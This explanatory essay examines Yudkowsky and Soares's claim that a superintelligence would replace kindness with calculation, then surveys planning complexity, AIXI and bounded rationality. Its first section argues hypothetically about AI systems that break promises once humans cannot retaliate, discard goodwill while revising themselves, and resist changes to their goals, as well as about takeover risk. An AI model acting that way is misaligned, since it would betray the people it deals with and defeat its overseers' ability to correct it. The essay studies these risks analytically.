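# Would a superhuman mind replace kindness with calculation, or still run on heuristics?

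## The claim that a smarter mind would calculate instead of being kind

A heuristic is a simple rule or habit that gives a good enough answer without working out the best one. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant, without calculating the ball's path. Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence consider kindness a heuristic too, where kindness means giving weight to another's welfare without first working out whether doing so benefits oneself. Early humans lived in small groups where goodwill tended to bring allies, and a habit of goodwill was easier to acquire than the ability to keep estimating who would be useful and when. These writers argue that a mind much more capable than a human one could make those estimates and so would not need the habit.

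The argument is part of a dispute over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence grown with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Some people hope that such a system would turn out benevolent, perhaps because a mind clever enough to understand pain would come to care about it, or because any agent that cheats loses trading partners and so learns to be fair. Yudkowsky and Soares answer these hopes in an online supplement to the book. They grant that kindness serves useful functions in people, but reply that other mechanisms can serve the same functions.

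*Human Values Are Contingent*, one of the supplement's essays, gives the general version of the claim. It suggests that friendship is a distant echo of the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love an echo of human mating patterns. These and family love "all blurred together into general kindness and goodwill", which the essay says looks like a shortcut that evolution took at one particular stage of brain development. It says people do many things by heuristic that a mind could in principle do by explicit reasoning, and that the social emotions date from a time when human ancestors were not yet smart enough to reason through such problems.

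Yudkowsky and Soares give empathy a similar history, which they call an oversimplified guess. An ape that needs to predict other apes can use its own reactions as a model of theirs, because their brains are similar. It then feels some of what it imagines, as when a person winces at seeing someone drop a rock on a toe. An AI in training has no such brain to reuse and must learn a model of people from scratch.

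### Curiosity as the model case

They work the argument out at length for curiosity, and most of what they say about kindness relies on that example. The argument depends on the difference between valuing something terminally, for its own sake, and valuing it instrumentally, only as a means to something else. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* illustrates this with a trip to buy orange juice, in which the shopper values the juice terminally and opening the car door instrumentally.

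Humans presumably evolved to enjoy finding things out because knowledge is often useful in ways nobody can foresee. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without this pleasure could still investigate things, so the choice between feeling curious and never investigating is a false dilemma. The useful part of curiosity is the value of information, the standard term for how much an agent can expect to gain by learning something before it acts. Suppose a discoloured patch of ground has one chance in a thousand of hiding something worth $500. Digging is then worth fifty cents on average. An agent that calculates this way, without feeling anything, will dig if the effort costs a dime but not if it costs a dollar.

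One objection is that the interesting cases have no such numbers to calculate with, as when someone pokes at odd-looking dirt for no reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that natural selection tuned people's sense of what to investigate on cases where investigating was useful. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes a person very curious, discoloured ground makes them a little curious, and waking to find their hand still attached to their wrist doesn't make them curious at all. Another kind of mind could look over the same history, form the concept of information that turns out valuable for non-obvious reasons, and adopt a policy of always investigating squawking, investigating discoloured ground when that takes little effort, and adjusting as results come in. It might do better than people, who were satisfied for a long time with Thor as an explanation of lightning.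 Students today often find the correct explanation dull, although it is far more useful.

The policy in this example, "always investigate squawking", is itself a rule of thumb, because it involves no fresh estimate each time. Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge this in a note, where they say that the textbook value of information sums over specific answers and their benefits, while a mind that has the concept could use looser generalizations. So the mind they describe still uses heuristics, but it has replaced a drive it enjoys satisfying with a rule it follows as a means to other ends and will drop when the rule stops being useful. The contrast between heuristics and calculation, which makes the claim striking, is partly a contrast between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it for what it leads to.

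They give two arguments, of unequal strength, that a smarter mind would replace a drive such as curiosity with calculation. The first concerns a mind that never had curiosity. It would see a pill that made discovery delightful much as a person would see a drug that made opening car doors delightful, as no help with getting the groceries and a possible distraction. The second concerns a mind that starts with the drive. Such a mind, they write, "might well choose to replace it" with a more efficient calculation. Their essay on reflection adds a condition, that the mind must lack the sort of emotional architecture that would make it fond of the impulse. The efficiency argument is much weaker for minds that have this fondness, as people do. For kindness, the second case matters more, because AI companies deliberately train their models to act considerately.

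Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about boredom. A bored person tries other activities and sometimes finds a better one. Decision theorists study the underlying problem as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, in which an agent faces many levers with unknown payouts and too little time to pull them all. A good strategy samples some levers, estimates how much the payouts vary, then settles on one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It uses up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe once, then makes the best one forever. It explores the alternatives, as boredom would prompt a person to do, without ever being bored.

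### From curiosity to friendship and honour

Yudkowsky and Soares give this account of curiosity, novelty and happiness, and say they could repeat it for honour, filial responsibility or friendship. A shorter page of the supplement, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, explicitly applies it to kindness, using the comparison of a submarine, which moves through the water perfectly well without swimming. Soares had made a related argument before the book in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), where he listed a reputation for honesty among the ways to win allies without niceness and added that a mind revising itself might discard whatever niceness it had.

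*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* spells out the argument for one social trait, honour. Keeping a promise benefits people who will deal with each other again, because the other party will remember. But the benefit comes later, and natural selection has trouble finding genes that make someone keep a promise only when reputation is at stake. An instinctive dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve, but it also operates when honesty brings no benefit. People sometimes keep their word after the other party has done its share and can offer nothing more, and a few choose death over dishonour. An agent able to track its reputation directly would keep the promises that benefit it and break the rest.

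A mind that replaces curiosity with a value-of-information estimate investigates roughly the same things, perhaps wasting less time on puzzle games. If it replaces honour with an estimate of reputational benefit, its behaviour changes exactly when the other party can no longer respond. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the treaties that European colonists broke once the tribes could no longer resist. Kindness would follow the same pattern, because it brings no benefit when the recipient is weak, and they expect humanity to be weak next to a superintelligence. They do allow that weaker AIs, trained to talk like honourable people, may keep their deals.

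Still, the analogy between curiosity and kindness is looser than the supplement's tone suggests. Curiosity corresponds to a textbook quantity, and honour at least corresponds to reputation. For friendship and goodwill, the supplement offers no matching quantity, only the suggestion that these feelings once secured allies. A mind may not be able to easily estimate what goodwill toward a particular stranger is worth over years, among observers who are trying to judge its character. That is harder than working out whether to dig up a patch of ground.

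### How far the authors commit themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that every AI will "coldly calculate" the value of information. They say language models may end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as happened to people. They think whatever moves an AI to investigate things will "probably be a third method", different from both human curiosity and pure calculation. A paragraph later, they call purely instrumental calculation the most likely method for a superintelligence, but not a guaranteed one. These two statements seem to conflict, though perhaps the first describes AIs that have only just become capable of such investigation and the second describes what they turn into. Yudkowsky and Soares are most confident in a weaker prediction, that AIs will not care about the specifically human form of curiosity.

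They also expect an AI's goals to be messy. The goals may conflict, change over time and concern the AI's own internal states. An AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about what to explore. The planner in the supplement has 200 different goals, including an unhuman sort of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. It adds them all into one score and takes whichever action scores highest. The supplement includes this planner to show that the human design is not the only one, and introduces it with the words "We aren't predicting that the first superintelligence would work like this." The AI whose only goal is tiny titanium cubes is a simpler version of the planner.

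A smarter mind need not be cold either. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical* answers its title question with a flat "No", and *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* warns against "mechanomorphism", the assumption that a mind made of mechanical parts must be rigid or unimaginative. They use "value of information" to describe a role that many kinds of reasoning could fill.

In a note to the planner example, they go beyond illustration and claim that any training method that makes an AI efficient with scarce resources tends to make its preferences consistent enough to be expressed as a score. If that is right, the planner is an exaggerated version of what training tends to produce; otherwise it is one possible design among many, and there is no special reason to expect future AIs to resemble it.

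### Idealized and bounded minds

The planner resembles the chooser economists have traditionally assumed, who has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to solve whatever optimization problem picks out the best one (*Bounded Rationality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024). Here, an "idealized optimizer" means an agent that always finds the action with the highest expected value without needing any computation. In the 1960s, the statistician Leonard Savage noticed how odd this standard can be. Someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

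In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with a more realistic one that has limited time, memory and computation. He called decision-making under these limits bounded rationality. His best-known example is satisficing, which means going through the options until one is good enough. Researchers have since catalogued many more such rules, including a social one called tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then doing whatever the other player did last.

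*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher then at the company Conjecture, sets out a more recent pair of terms for how a mind with limits might divide its work. Direct optimization means searching for the best answer each time a problem comes up. Amortized optimization means learning a mapping from problems to answers in advance, so that each new answer takes little computation. A visitor who compares every route from the station to the hotel on a map is optimizing directly. A taxi driver with twenty years' experience turns left out of the station without comparing routes, having already done so over thousands of fares.

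Millidge writes a formula for each, framed for a problem in statistics. In more general notation, let $x$ be the problem, $y$ a possible answer, and $C(y;x)$ a measure of how bad that answer is for that problem. Direct optimization is

$$y^{*}(x) = \arg\min_{y} \; C(y; x),$$

which means: among the possible answers to this one problem, find the least bad. Amortized optimization is

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{*}) \sim D}\big[\, L\big(y^{*},\, g_{\phi}(x)\big) \,\big].$$

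Here $D$ is a collection of problems paired with good answers, $g_{\phi}$ is a function with adjustable settings $\phi$ (now usually a neural network), and $L$ measures how far the function's output is from the good answer. The minimization over $\phi$ happens once, across the whole collection. After that, the answer to a new problem $x$ is $g_{\phi^{*}}(x)$, with no further search over $y$.

A learned shortcut can be thousands of times faster than solving each problem from scratch. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) explains that "amortized" means spreading out a cost, and gives the example of a network that learns compressed descriptions of handwritten digits. Solving a batch of 1,024 of its optimization problems from scratch takes 8 seconds, while the trained shortcut reaches solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos adds that such shortcuts work best when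 answers vary predictably with problems and the range of problems is not too wide. Outside that range, direct search works better. Millidge notes that with unlimited computing power, direct search finds the true best answer, whereas an amortized system only gets better at reproducing what its examples imply. A chess program can search with just the rules and a great deal of computation, but it needs millions of games to rely on a learned mapping instead.

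Most capable systems mix calculation with heuristics. The Go program AlphaGo used learned judgments to choose which moves to search. People also mix them, relying on habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy.

In this vocabulary, kindness is an amortized answer. Natural selection did the computation over many generations, and each person inherits a quick mapping from "someone is hurt" to "help". The swap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would replace kindness with either a direct calculation or a different amortized rule that the mind holds only as a means. Their own model case, curiosity, shows why it matters which of the two they need. In a discussion under the post, Millidge says that exploring to gain the most information is probably close to the best policy, but that the gain is hard to compute because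 an agent must keep close track of its own uncertainty, which deep-learning models mostly discard. Researchers who train agents by reward therefore often add a drive for novelty to the reward, as a heuristic that plays the role of curiosity, and find that it helps. This is evidence against the direct version of the swap for systems of this kind, but not against the version in which a better rule replaces a worse one.

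### What a calculation is for

Every calculation of this kind needs an aim from outside itself. Yudkowsky made the point years before the book, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), with a decision system of four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. A man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. The expected utilities are

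$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3,$$

so he gives her the penicillin. Swap the two utilities and the same arithmetic, with the same medical facts, tells him to withhold it. The caring is all in the 1 and the 0.

Yudkowsky says in the same essay that this scheme is an inefficient way to make decisions in the real world. Once an action stands for a whole plan, the number of plans to compare grows exponentially with their length. Instrumental values shorten the search, because a planner that has noticed that B usually leads to C can aim at B without tracing every path, provided it notices when the pattern fails. A person who wants to get into a car does not normally rip the door off with a steam shovel, although that would also let them in. On this account, instrumental values are themselves heuristics, stored results that save computation.

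Whether a method improves on a heuristic depends on what the heuristic is for, and kindness has two possible purposes. Natural selection favoured it because it brought allies and, through them, descendants. A kind person, though, usually wants the other person to be well and gives no thought to descendants. A nurse might always go first to whichever patient is crying loudest. If the nurse wants the patients to recover, a better method is to assess who needs help most, and the patients will be better off. If the nurse wants only a good reference from the hospital, a better method, with the same amount of calculation, is to go to whichever patient the manager is watching.

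Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a smarter mind need not give up its values. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they write that an AI will repair whatever it currently regards as a flaw. Their example is an AI that makes titanium cubes and refuses to become a seeker of happiness because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a mind that valued people's welfare for its own sake would refuse to become indifferent, since that would mean less welfare. But they think AIs are unlikely to start with such a value in the right form, or to keep it as they revise themselves. Their claim therefore depends on what an AI will want as well as on how well it calculates, and greater intelligence improves only the calculation.

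### Three separate questions

If no physical mind can do without heuristics, then no possible machine is an idealized optimizer, and arguments that assume one need repair. But a mind that relies on heuristics need not be kind. A chess program uses many shortcuts, none of them kind, and a superintelligence might run on millions of rules of thumb, none of which favours people.

Whether such a mind would keep kindness among its heuristics depends on how hard it is to work out, case by case, when helping others benefits it, how much damage a wrong estimate does, and whether others can see how it decides and treat it accordingly. It also depends on whether the mind values others' welfare for its own sake. If it does, kindness is not a shortcut to some other goal, and efficiency gives no reason to drop it. An argument from efficiency can at most show that a selfish agent would do well to keep a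 habit of goodwill towards those who can affect it, and humans facing a superintelligence might not be among them.

Training may not produce a mind that would replace kindness with calculation. To make that swap, a system would have to represent its aims separately from its habits, notice that a habit serves an aim badly, and be able to change the habit. The planner with 200 wants is built to do all of this. A network that has learned a large stock of quick responses might do none of it, and Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that runs mostly on learned responses.

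## Theory: the cost of working out the best action

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a planner with 200 goals. To score an action, it has to work out the consequences, which depend on how the world responds, what the planner does next, how the world responds to that, and so on for as far ahead as the planner looks. Whether a physical mind could do without heuristics depends largely on how much computation this takes.

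### The formula for the fully rational action

In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrates the calculation with Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, and many of the incoming rockets are cheap and badly aimed, so the control system has to compare the expected harm from a rocket with the cost of stopping it.

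Omohundro then gives a formula for a system that acts over many steps. At each step $t$, from 1 to $N$, the system receives a sensation $s_t$ and produces an action $a_t$. Let $s_{1:N}$ stand for the whole sequence of sensations from step 1 to step $N$, and $a_{1:N}$ for the whole sequence of actions. A utility function $U(s_{1:N})$ gives the value of each complete sequence of sensations. A probability function $P(s_{1:N} \mid a_{1:N})$ gives the chance of receiving that sequence after a given sequence of actions. With a star to mark a rational choice, Omohundro's formula comes to

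$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{s_{t+1:N}} U(s_{1:N})\; P\big(s_{1:N}\mid a_{1:t-1},\,a,\,a^{*}_{t+1:N}\big).$$

The left-hand side is the rational action at step $t$, given everything that has happened so far. The sum on the right covers every sequence of sensations that could still follow, with the value of each multiplied by its probability. The $\arg\max$ picks the action with the greatest total. The terms after the bar are the actions already taken, the action under consideration, $a$, and the rational choices at all later steps. The same formula defines those later choices, so the system has to work out the last step first and then go backwards. Learning needs no separate term, because the sensations already received change the probabilities of later ones.

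The cost follows from counting histories. Let $S$ be the number of possible sensations at each step and $A$ the number of possible actions. Every step multiplies the number of possible histories by $S \times A$, so after $N$ steps there are $S^N A^N$ of them. Finding the value and probability of one history means reading through its $N$ steps. That gives about

$$N \cdot S^N \cdot A^N$$

operations, which is Omohundro's figure. Working back through the tree, averaging over sensations and keeping the best action at each point, adds comparatively little.

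Working backwards already takes far less computation than listing every contingency plan and comparing them all. With ten sensations, ten actions and only two steps, a plan has to fix an action for each of the 10 possible first sensations and each of the 100 possible pairs of sensations, so there are $10^{110}$ different plans. Working backwards takes about 20,000 operations.

### How far ahead a physical computer could look

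With ten possible sensations and ten possible actions at each step, looking twenty steps ahead takes about $2 \times 10^{41}$ operations, and looking forty steps ahead takes about $4 \times 10^{81}$. Each further step multiplies the number of operations by roughly a hundred, so a computer a million times as powerful can look three steps further ahead.

Physics limits computing power. Under quantum mechanics, any system needs a minimum time to move from one distinguishable state to another, and that time shrinks as the system's energy grows. A system with average energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations a second, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, applies this limit to a one-kilogram computer. By $E = mc^2$, the computer has about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules of energy, which allows $5.4258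 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors leaves the total unchanged, because each processor runs more slowly. Lloyd does not guarantee that anyone will ever reach this limit. Ordinary laptops fall far short of it, partly because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles and isn't available for computing.

| Steps ahead | Operations | Time for one kilogram at Lloyd's limit |
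|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{41}$ | under a nanosecond |
| 25 | $2.5 \times 10^{51}$ | about 5 seconds |
| 30 | $3 \times 10^{61}$ | about 1,750 years |
| 40 | $4 \times 10^{81}$ | about $2 \times 10^{23}$ years |

A bigger machine helps surprisingly little. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the same limit, would finish forty steps in about two weeks, but fifty steps would take it about $5 \times 10^{18}$ years, hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

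Ten possible sensations is also very few. A picture made of 300 black or white pixels can take $2^{300}$ forms, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. If an agent sees one such picture and has ten actions, the sum for a single step has more terms than the forty-step sum above.

### Large numbers and hard problems

These figures show how much computation one method needs, and a problem with a vast number of possibilities isn't necessarily hard. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel (2006) used the game of nim to answer people who say that chess is difficult because it has so many possible moves. In nim, players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but it has a very easy winning strategy.

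*Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine, 2012), a survey of the mathematics of games, gives a method for playing Nim without looking ahead. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110. Every column contains an even number of 1s, so whoever moves next will lose to an opponent who knows the method.

Planners can sometimes make similar savings. Suppose that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken, and that the value of a history is the sum of its rewards. Theorists call this a Markov decision process. The planner then needs to consider each state only once per step, however the world reached it. With ten states, ten actions and forty steps, it averages over ten next states for each combination of step, state and action. That takes $40 \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 = 40{,}000$ operations,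 compared with $4 \times 10^{81}$ for the general formula.

The difficulty is the number of states. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has $2^{300}$ possible states. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) therefore distinguish between theory, in which these problems have efficient solutions, and practice, in which large ones still needed better algorithms.

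An argument that a mind cannot calculate its best action has to show that every method is slow, including methods nobody has thought of. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. A method is normally called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. P is the class of problems that have such a method. NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME those that it can solve in exponential time. Each class includes the one before it. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and an efficient method for it would yield an efficient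 method for every other problem in the class.

Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though theorists generally believe it. EXPTIME is provably larger.

### What theorists have proved about planning, hidden information and games

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied a simple kind of planning modelled on STRIPS, an early planning program. A list of true-or-false conditions describes the world. Each operator (an action, such as moving a block) has preconditions that must hold beforehand and postconditions that it makes true or false. The starting state is fully known, and actions never fail. The planner only has to decide whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal, not find the best one.

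Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. The proof takes any computer program that runs in a limited amount of memory and builds a planning problem whose operators imitate the program's steps, so that a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. A fast general planner could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Bylander notes that calling planning intractable assumes that P and PSPACE differ. He also argues that an intractable theory cannot explain intelligence because "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations".

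Finding the best policy is harder when some information is hidden. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that an agent that can see the state of the world can find the best policy in polynomial time, but that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the agent has only partial evidence about the state. The paper also considered an agent that does most of its computation in advance, as in amortized optimization. It showed that, most likely, no procedure that runs in polynomial time and memory can act optimally in all such problems, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Longer training therefore does not, in general, produce a small, fast system that acts optimally.

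Estimating what goodwill toward a stranger is worth is a problem of this kind. Whether the stranger will return a favour, or tell others about a slight, depends on intentions and conversations that the helper does not see. This counts against the idea that a clever enough mind could simply compute the exact answer, though it does not prove that this particular estimate is hard, because a hard general problem can have easy cases.

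For games, theorists have proved a stronger result that rests on no unproved assumption. In 1981 Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete in chess generalized to a board of any size, according to *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022). Demaine lists checkers and Go as EXPTIME-complete too, with Go played under the Japanese rule on repeated positions. He calls such results some of the few "true lower bounds" in complexity theory, because any possible algorithm needs exponential time on the worst positions.

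The most secure results are also rather remote from the games people play. Ordinary chess has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so in principle one enormous table would settle it. The exponential result also depends on allowing games of unlimited length. If White has to win within a number of moves that is polynomial in the size of the board, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete, and its hardness is conditional again. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), who proved an earlier hardness result for Go, remarked that it had no obvious bearing on play from an empty board, because it concerned arbitrary positions. A proof about the hardest positions anyone could construct may have little to do with those that arise in a real game.

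### AIXI, an optimizer that no computer can run

A sufficiently large computer would eventually solve all of these problems, but no computer could work out the best action for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Omohundro's formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from. AIXI takes them from a mixture of all the computer programs that could be generating its sensations. A program that is $\ell$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more. Programs that predict the wrong sensations drop out as evidence arrives. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture.

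No computer can work out the mixture exactly. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a length $\ell$ and runs each for at most $t$ steps. It takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^{\ell}$ steps per action. If $\ell$ is 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, $2^{\ell}$ is again about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

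AIXI, the purest example of an idealized optimizer, is useful as a definition of perfect behaviour. Anyone who uses it to draw conclusions about a machine people might build has to show separately that the machine would behave like AIXI in the relevant respect.

### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Many hardness results depend on assumptions stronger than the belief that P and PSPACE differ. One of the most popular, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of clauses is satisfied. Each clause requires at least one of three variables, or their negations, to be true. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$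 steps.

In late October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, explains OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its algorithm decides a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent still grows with $n$, but slightly more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, which refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm also handles clauses of any fixed length, which refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of the other algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies produced proofs that a computer can check.

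Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support. One concerned cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The obvious way to find a clique of size $k$ among $n$ points is to try every group of $k$, which takes about $n^k$ steps, and the hypothesis implied that nobody could do much better. Fortnow points out that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Theorists now need another reason to believe them.

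The lower bound for planning also becomes weaker. Bylander showed how to turn a 3-SAT formula into a planning problem with two conditions for each variable and one for each clause, so under the hypothesis some planning problems would have needed exponential time. Without it, planning in general still probably needs more than polynomial time, but methods somewhat faster than exhaustive search may exist.

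The new algorithm leaves P versus NP open and does not affect the other results. The results of Bylander and of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis assume only that P and PSPACE differ, and the results on generalized chess and Go need no such assumption. The algorithm also does not extend to all of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

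The algorithm also doesn't make any real calculation faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider used the original paper's settings to work out when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. In the version that attains the main bound, this happens only when the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so the algorithm tries every combination on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

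An AI system found a method that many specialists had thought impossible, so a hardness proof that rests on unproven assumptions is a weaker limit on future minds than it may seem. This is a good reason to separate such proofs from those that need no assumptions. The new method does not make exact planning seem any more feasible, because it is an improvement only on problems larger than any physical machine will ever encounter.

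### Worst cases and ordinary ones

A more serious objection is that all these proofs concern the worst case. A problem is intractable if every method of solving it is slow on some instances, but the instances a mind actually meets might all be easy.

There is plenty of evidence that many real problems are easier than the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) contrasts Bylander's hardness proof with the many planning programs that succeed across a wide range of tasks, and cites his explanation that practical planners exploit the structure of their particular domain. Bylander also reported that most planning problems have efficient solutions under certain assumptions about which problems come up. There is a similar gap between theory and practice for 3-SAT. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new 3-SAT algorithm will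 never beat the search method in existing practical solvers. He adds that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of examples of real problems that would need P to equal NP.

Accepting a good answer in place of the best one can also avoid most of the computation. In the blocks world, a standard test in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time, finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. But a planner can easily find a sequence that works by putting every block on the table and then building the desired stacks from the bottom up, which moves no block more than twice.

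Sampling helps with the sums. A planner that faces $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible pictures doesn't need to consider them all, because the sum is an average, and 10,000 random draws estimate an average to within about a hundredth of the typical spread of the values. Looking many steps ahead is harder, because even with only ten samples for each of ten actions, the tree still grows a hundredfold at every step. The planner has to stop somewhere and judge how promising a situation is without playing it out, as chess and Go programs do. That judgement is a heuristic, so in this sense even a mind that calculates a great deal needs heuristics to finish the calculation.

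The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that approximating an intractable calculation can be intractable too. Researchers whose theory of the mind requires such a calculation often say that the brain merely approximates it, but this explains little until someone identifies what makes the problems people face easier than the general case.

Decisions with hidden information are an example. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for several versions of the problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor, or any fixed amount, of the best unless standard beliefs, such as the belief that P and NP differ, are false. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even if the agent considers only small policies for a limited number of steps, no known efficient method finds the best one,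 so a mind that relies on rules of thumb will probably not have the best possible ones.

But a guarantee is again a statement about the worst case. A planner without one may do very well on nearly every problem it meets and badly only on a few strange ones that do not come up in practice. Van Rooij's argument is strong against the claim that approximation always takes little computation, but it leaves open how much computation useful approximations take in business, war or friendship. That depends on the structure of those activities, which the theorems do not describe.

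We can therefore safely rule out a physical mind that always finds the best action in a world as complicated as this one. We can't rule out superhuman planning, which only requires a mind to approximate better than people do. Omohundro concluded that rational action "must be approximated", and he expected systems with more computing power to progress from fixed responses through learning and deliberation towards full rationality. He also argued that a powerful enough approximate planner would still try to protect itself and acquire resources. The complexity results don't contradict that argument.

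## Theory: when a rule beats a calculation

A mind that can't work out its best action exactly still has to decide how much to calculate. It could take the first acceptable option, compare a few, or spend a week on the question, but it can't use that time for anything else. Since the 1950s, economists, computer scientists and psychologists have tried to define the best way to decide when deciding takes time and effort. Their work is relevant to kindness because it identifies conditions under which even a selfish agent does better by helping people out of habit than by calculating each time whether helping is in its interest.

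### From good enough to the best program

Simon's satisficer needs a standard for what counts as good enough, which he called an aspiration level. In *Resource-rational analysis*, the cognitive scientists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give the example of someone who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, this person can take it and never look at the remaining five. Simon gave no general account of how high the standard should be, or when another procedure would do better. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) mentions a letter in which Simon told the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that he had kept the idea of bounded rationality vague on purpose, to make people think about alternatives.

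Other theorists wanted an exact definition. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent maximizes expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian rejected perfect rationality, the idealized optimizer's standard, because no physical agent can meet it outside trivial environments. AI researchers had mostly aimed at what they call calculative rationality, where the agent eventually returns the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program with this property finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

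Under Good's proposal, which they call metalevel rationality, the agent finds the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision. But working out how much to think also takes thinking, and they point out that this problem is often harder than the original decision.

Their solution was to compare whole programs instead of single decisions. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that can run on it, and $E$ the environment it works in. Let $V(l, M, E)$ measure how well the machine does in that environment when it runs program $l$. The bounded-optimal program is

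$$l^{*}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,E).$$

Some program always meets this standard, because each program is compared only with others that the same machine could run. Russell and Subramanian apply the idea to an automated mail sorter. If letters keep arriving while the machine is still reading an address, a slow program that reads perfectly can do worse than a fast one that makes a few mistakes. A designer, evolution or a training process can select the program beforehand, so the machine doesn't have to work out that its program is the best one.

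Limits on memory can also lead two rational agents to cooperate when unlimited agents would not, which leaves both better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. If two unlimited reasoners know how many rounds they will play, both defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that a nearly cooperative equilibrium exists if the number of internal states each player can be in is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Roughly, a player needs memory to pick out the last round and defect in it, and may not have enough.

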